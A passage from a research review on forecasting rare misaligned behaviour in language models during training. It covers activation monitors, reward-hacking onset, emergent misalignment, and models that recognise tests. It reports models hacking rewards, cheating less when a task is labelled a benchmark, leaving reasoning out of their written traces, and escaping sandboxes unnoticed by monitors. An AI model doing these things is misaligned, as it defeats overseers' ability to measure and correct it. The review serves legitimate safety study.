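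For a stricter test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on reckless stories about extreme sports and, in separate runs, on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. The safe stories also changed the models a lot. Llama's activations moved 72 percent as far along the seven directions as they did with the reckless stories, and Qwen's 65 percent. These are the misalignment rates at the end of fine-tuning:

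| Model | Reckless: measured | Reckless: predicted | Safe: measured | Safe: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 14.7% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 16.3% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0% | 0.6% |

For every model, the monitor correctly predicted more misalignment after the reckless stories than after the safe ones, and all its predictions for the safe stories were below the 6 percent alarm level. The predicted rates were less accurate. Each measured rate for the safe stories comes from about 216 test answers (three runs of 72). If none of them is misaligned, the true rate is probably below 1.4 percent, so the predictions for Mistral and Llama were at least two to three times too high.

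The ranking also held up better than the predicted rates when conditions changed. When the researchers reworded the instructions used to find the seven directions, the AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, but the share of missed checkpoints at the same alarm level rose from 1.8 to 8.8 percent. The main experiments trained only a small set of added weights. On runs that updated all of a model's weights, the same monitors missed about 22 percent of checkpoints.

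Larger changes caused complete failures. A monitor fitted to the four smaller models missed all 55 checkpoints above 6 percent in Qwen 2.5 14B. Fitting it to earlier runs of that model reduced the misses to nine. When a model was already misaligned before fine-tuning began, the original monitor never raised an alarm.

The seven directions are available before training, but the rest of the monitor has to be trained on earlier runs, including some that became misaligned. In one test, the researchers left out the bad-advice and extreme-sports data, so three of the four models had few or no examples above 6 percent to learn from. The monitor then missed 68 percent of the dangerous checkpoints. For now, its most practical use is in deciding when to run behavioral tests like those Schreiber and Goldstein ran at every saved checkpoint.

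### From a signal to a probability

Nobody has yet converted any of these signals into a reliable probability of a rare behavior. The trait monitor comes closest because it predicts a percentage, but it was trained on rates measured on 72 answers, where one misaligned answer counts as 1.4 percent. In a sample of that size, a checkpoint with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would show no misaligned answers 93 percent of the time, and a checkpoint with a rate of 1 in a million would almost always show none. Because the training data record nearly all such rates as zero, the monitor can't learn to tell them apart.

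PRIME's combined score is also a percentage, but it counts answers that show an understanding of hacks, and its relation to the actual hack rate changed with the reward. The toxic persona feature's activity has no natural conversion into a rate. Wu and Hilton's activation methods estimate probabilities, but only for single tokens.

Converting the signal into a rate would require checkpoints where researchers know both the signal and the true low rate. Measuring a rate near 1 in 10,000 takes about 110,000 responses, so 20 such checkpoints would require about 2.2 million. The results might apply only to one model and one reward.

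A developer can already use a signal to decide where to sample. If the signal is unusually high at two of 20 checkpoints, drawing 110,000 responses at those two takes a tenth of the effort of testing all 20. But the other 18 would remain untested, and their low signals would not show that the behavior was rarer there.

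## Whether a weak early propensity foretells a strong later one

An early estimate can serve as a forecast only if behaviors that start out more common also tend to become dominant sooner. For behaviors that training rewards, a simple model shows how much the initial rate should matter, and the result depends heavily on the training algorithm.

### How a rewarded behavior grows

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when it shows a behavior and 0 otherwise, and a single adjustable logit controls the behavior's probability p. Plain policy gradient, a basic reinforcement learning method, raises this logit at each step by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), so the logit barely increases when the behavior occurs only once in 10,000 responses. The number of steps the behavior needs to reach 50 percent is roughly proportional to 1/p₀, where p₀ is its initial rate.

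Natural policy gradient removes this handicap by rescaling each step according to how much it changes the model's probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that its updates are identical to an older rule called multiplicative weights, which *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes in this form:

new probability = old probability × exp(η × value) / normalizer

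Here η is the step size, the value is the behavior's expected reward, and the normalizer makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simple example, each step multiplies the odds of the behavior by e^η, however rare it is. Its log-odds therefore rise by η per step, so the number of steps to reach 50 percent is roughly proportional to ln(1/p₀).

The table compares the two, with step sizes chosen so that a behavior starting at 1 in 100 takes 100 steps under both:

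| Initial rate | Steps to 50%, natural policy gradient | Steps to 50%, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 9,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 924,000 |

If a researcher estimates an initial rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in a million, the behavior would arrive 100 steps later than forecast under natural policy gradient. Under plain policy gradient, it would take 100 times as long as forecast and would probably never arrive.

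Real training fits neither column exactly. The runs in *SimHack* used GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each rollout by subtracting the average reward of all rollouts from the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. In a group of 16, a hack scores 3.9 if the other 15 rollouts fail, but only 1 if half the group hacks. This favors rare behaviors, but in the simple model it speeds up early growth only about fourfold, and the time to onset is still roughly proportional to 1/p₀ for behaviors much rarer than 1 in 16. Wang and colleagues' finding that log probabilities change at a roughly constant rate fits natural policy gradient better, although they measured it on ordinary texts.

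How a behavior's propensity changes during training also depends on the behaviors it competes with. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes an experiment with plain policy gradient and three actions. When the best action started at 5 percent probability and the second-best at 1 percent, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When those starting probabilities were swapped, the policy first shifted toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

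Even the early trend can mislead. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem with many successive decisions in which the score of the best action falls early in training. A developer extrapolating from that decline would conclude that the action was disappearing.

Growth also depends on how the behavior is distributed across prompts. Suppose the average rate is 1 in 10,000 because 1 percent of prompts have a rate of 1 percent and the rest have a rate of zero. If each prompt had its own logit, plain policy gradient would make the behavior common on those few prompts after about 100 steps, compared with 9,300 steps if every prompt had the same rate. In a real network, the behavior could then spread from those prompts to others.

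### Waiting for the first occurrence

Both columns of the table assume that training follows the exact average update. In practice, growth can't start until a sampled rollout shows the behavior, which takes 1/p₀ rollouts on average. With 256 rollouts per step, as is usual in *SimHack*, this is about 39 steps for a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 3,900 steps for 1 in a million. For very rare behaviors, this wait can be much longer than the growth that follows, so the time to onset depends on 1/p₀ even under natural policy gradient.

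The wait is also random, so even a developer who knew the initial rate exactly could not predict when a particular run would produce its first case. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, one run in 20 would produce its first case within two steps, and another one in 20 would still have none after 117 steps.

### Two studies of reward hacking

*SimHack* cites a blog post by Jessica Li as evidence that the initial rate is informative. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Li used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps:

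| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarer words always took longer. Li describes the relationship as logarithmic above 1 percent, where each doubling of the initial rate saves three to five steps. Below that, the relationship appears to get steeper, not flatter as Li describes it. "Forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight" and took seven fewer steps, while "copper" was only twice as common as "Tuesday" and took at least 55 fewer. One would expect this if the wait for early examples matters more as a word gets rarer.

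The lowest rates are very uncertain, though. The percentages in the table match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 stories for the three rarest words. If the sample was 640 stories, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115, and the counts are too small to show which of the three words was rarest. "Tuesday" also fits badly into a forest story. Training on it changed the kind of story the model wrote, while "copper" fitted in easily as a copper key or copper-colored leaves. This difference could explain part of the delay.

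Li concludes that no hack is too rare for training to find. The experiment supports this only for rates down to about 1 in 600. At that rate, the word appears about once every five batches of 128 stories. A word with a rate of 1 in a million would have about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all in the 12,800 stories of one run.

Li's other experiments show that the initial rate is only part of the explanation, because the hack also spread faster when the model had little to gain from doing the visible task better. The model wrote short texts under several formal rules, such as using no commas, and the hidden reward was for the word "silver". The prompts and the hidden reward stayed the same, but the scoring of the visible task changed. "Silver" reached 50 percent after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did, and after 77 steps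 when the visible score could improve gradually on seven rules.

Li also found that the variation in the hidden reward between responses peaked within two steps of the hack becoming dominant. The peak gives no early warning because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is always largest when p is 50 percent.

*SimHack* provides more evidence that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Its 325 runs trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In 305 runs, the model could write the function that tested its own program. In the other 20, it could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to examples shown in the prompt. The team defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked.

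A model with a higher initial hack rate sometimes reached onset much later than one with a lower rate. However, the dataset has only two starting models and two loopholes, which gives too few initial rates to show how well the initial rate predicts onset across many models.

The evidence on training recipes is stronger. Using the same model and problems, the team tried four problem orderings designed to delay hacking, and onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings. Under natural policy gradient, an equally large delay would require lowering the initial hacking rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

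Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. The team suggests this is because the hard problems then come later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Under GRPO, if 15 of 16 rollouts solve the problem and one hacks, all of them earn full reward and the hack gains no advantage, but if the other 15 fail, its advantage is 3.9. More rollouts per prompt also made hacking start earlier, probably by raising the chance of sampling a rare hack.

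The most common early form of a hack was not always the one that grew. In the runs with visible examples, most programs that passed only those examples were at first honest mistakes, and far fewer were clearly hard-coded. Hard-coding later became the most common form, much as deliberate cheating did in EleutherAI's experiment.

### Simulating a run before training

Because the initial rate isn't enough, the team built a simulator that also accounts for the training recipe. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. These start at the rates measured before training, from 1,024 responses per problem for the self-testing loophole and 256 for the hard-coding one.

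At each simulated step, the simulator picks problems in the recipe's order and draws random outcomes for them. It scores the outcomes much as GRPO would, then adjusts the log-odds of hacking and of solving correctly on every problem, including those it did not pick. It estimates from real runs how strongly a hack on one problem affects the others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of onset times.

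In the main test, the team fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. It then predicted the onset for eight recipes on the larger model. To judge the predictions, the team ran each recipe ten times and repeatedly split the runs into two groups of five. One group provided the true answer, and the other served as a competing forecast:

| | Simulator | Five real runs |
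|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator outperformed real runs partly because the sample of real runs was small. Onset varies so much by chance that two groups of five identical runs differed by almost a quarter on average. Even a perfect forecast would typically have missed by about 17 percent, because it would have been scored against medians of only five runs. Some of the simulator's success is therefore probably luck. Both methods had zero error for one recipe, which used a lower learning rate, probably because hacking didn't become dominant before those runs ended and the team recorded such runs as reaching onset at the last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9 percent for the simulator and 26.9 percent for the real runs.

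A developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over needs to know how early it might happen, not only when it typically does. The simulator was barely better than five real runs at estimating this early point, measured as the 20th percentile. It is better suited to choosing between recipes. The ten small runs used to fit it took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves compute when a developer compares three or more recipes.

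The simulator needs earlier runs in which hacking rose sharply on the same problems with the same loophole, so it can help forecast when a known hack will spread but not whether a new one will appear. It also needs a nonzero starting rate, so when a problem's baseline sample contains no hacks, it substitutes a small positive number. If 1,024 responses contain no hacks, the true rate could still be anything up to about 0.3 percent. For a behavior that never appeared in any baseline sample, the forecast would therefore depend on a number the researchers had chosen.

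Measurements taken during the run could supplement such a forecast. Beigi and colleagues' score rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking began, and EleutherAI's early slopes ranked exploits well even when its estimated rates were far too low.

### Misalignment that seems to emerge late

In emergent misalignment, the bad examples come from the fine-tuning data, so the initial tendency may matter less. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, a model's initial alignment did not predict how much more misaligned it became after training on insecure code than on secure code (a correlation of −0.15). Model size was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. However, these results are based on average alignment scores, so they provide little evidence about whether a low initial rate of misaligned answers would have been informative.

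The random seed also affected the results. Three models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other. Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both, but its last passing checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

In the seven runs that ended misaligned, the last checkpoint to pass the alignment test had learned 93 percent of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment emerges late, from continued training after the task is nearly learned. But a checkpoint passed if its average alignment score was not significantly lower than that of a model trained on secure code, and this test can't detect rare misalignment.

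At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 720 responses contains no misaligned answer 49 percent of the time. Even when one appears, it hardly changes the average score. If a misaligned answer scores 8 points lower than a normal one on the ten-point scale, a rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers the average by 0.008 points. Among the published comparisons whose p-values allow the calculation, the most precise required a difference of about 0.34 points for significance. A checkpoint could therefore have shown no significant difference even with about 4 percent of its answers badly misaligned.

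Some comparisons seem to have used much smaller samples. For one seed of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a difference of 1.34 points at the end of training was not significant (p = 0.205). On a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that large can have that p-value only if at least one of the two models had about 45 scored responses or fewer. Schreiber and Goldstein left some code responses out of the scoring, which may explain the small sample.

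The method for choosing the checkpoint also favors late ones. The search started at the end of the run and moved backward until a checkpoint passed the test. If misalignment is just strong enough for the test to detect it half the time, a misaligned checkpoint will often pass by chance, and the search will stop there.

Misalignment that grows steadily from the start could therefore appear to emerge late. Suppose its rate rises tenfold every eight steps, from 1 in a million at the start to 1 in 10 at step 40. A test that detects only rates above 4 percent would first detect it at about step 37, while one that detects rates as low as 1 in 1,000 would do so at step 24. Schreiber and Goldstein's data are consistent with both steady growth and a sudden late rise.

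Their results on bad medical advice, which is closer in subject to the alignment questions, were less reassuring. Misalignment appeared in all 12 models, on average after only 38.6 percent of the task, and no run kept 90 percent of the task without it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also casts doubt on whether careful training can separate learning the task from becoming misaligned. It tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and data, and none improved broad alignment while keeping the training loss as low.

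In *Emergent Misalignment*, presented at a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for a milder behavior that might give advance warning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct and flawed medical and mathematical data and saved a checkpoint every two steps. A judge model scored responses from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for "evil", meaning an intent to harm or manipulate. With flawed medical data, the hallucination score rose from step 2 onward, and the evil score began to rise at steps 14 to 16.

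Park and colleagues report that hallucination led the evil score by 18 to 22 checkpoints, but this doesn't fit their other numbers. With a checkpoint every two steps, the evil score began to rise at the seventh or eighth checkpoint, so a lead measured from onset to onset can't have been longer than eight checkpoints. Rising hallucination also wasn't specific to runs in which the evil score rose. With flawed mathematical data, the hallucination score rose above 60 while the evil score stayed close to zero, so a developer who treated rising hallucination as a warning would have raised a false alarm in those runs.

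Park and colleagues' "near zero" scores don't rule out rare misalignment either. If one response in 1,000 scored 100 for evil and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.1. They don't report how many responses they sampled per checkpoint. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such response requires about 3,000 samples. Sampling that many at every checkpoint, across six runs with over 200 checkpoints each, would have meant judging around 4 million responses.

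Neither study could therefore have reliably detected a misalignment rate of 1 in 1,000 at the checkpoints that appeared free of misalignment. Their results show when misalignment became common enough to affect an average, which is useful for deciding when to stop a run, but they do not show whether it was already present at a low rate and growing.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

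The forecasts above assume that a model behaves the same way when researchers measure it as it does elsewhere. If it doesn't, the measured rate applies only to behavior under test. Neither more samples nor importance sampling will correct this, because both estimate what the model does on the test prompts.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 responses when it doesn't suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it never suspects a test at an early checkpoint but suspects one in 90 percent of its responses at a later checkpoint, the measured rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, even though its behavior in ordinary use may not have improved.

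Telling models that a task comes from a benchmark can change how their cheating rates compare. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two successive Anthropic models on a coding task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added a line to the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent, but Claude Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 percent. The newer model therefore cheated a little over half as often as the older one without the line and about one-eighth as often with it. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task.

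Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was supposed to measure did. Performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A rate measured in tests is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the rate in use.

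*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that newer models are also harder to judge because several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

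One such property is that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the tested models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to. This matters for studies that track a behavior through training by reading the model's reasoning, as EleutherAI did when it searched for words such as "cheat". If later checkpoints write down less of their reasoning, the measured rate can fall because the judge has less reasoning to assess.

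AISI also tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. As 凤凰网科技 reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it succeeded in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI found that models sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored. If monitoring caused some of the refusals, the overall success rate could be higher in a setting that looked unmonitored.

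A low rate can be intentional. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) shows that current models can take an action at a low rate when instructed to.

How much this matters for an early estimate depends on what the developer wants to forecast. Reinforcement learning rewards what a model does in the training environment, even if the model recognizes that environment as artificial. The rate on training prompts, under training's own sampling settings, is therefore the right starting point for predicting how a hack will grow there. Predicting what the finished model will do for its users requires prompts that resemble real use, at both the early checkpoint and the late one. If the model gets better at recognizing tests during training, its early rates may be closer to its real behavior than its late ones, and comparing the two would understate how much the behavior had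 grown.
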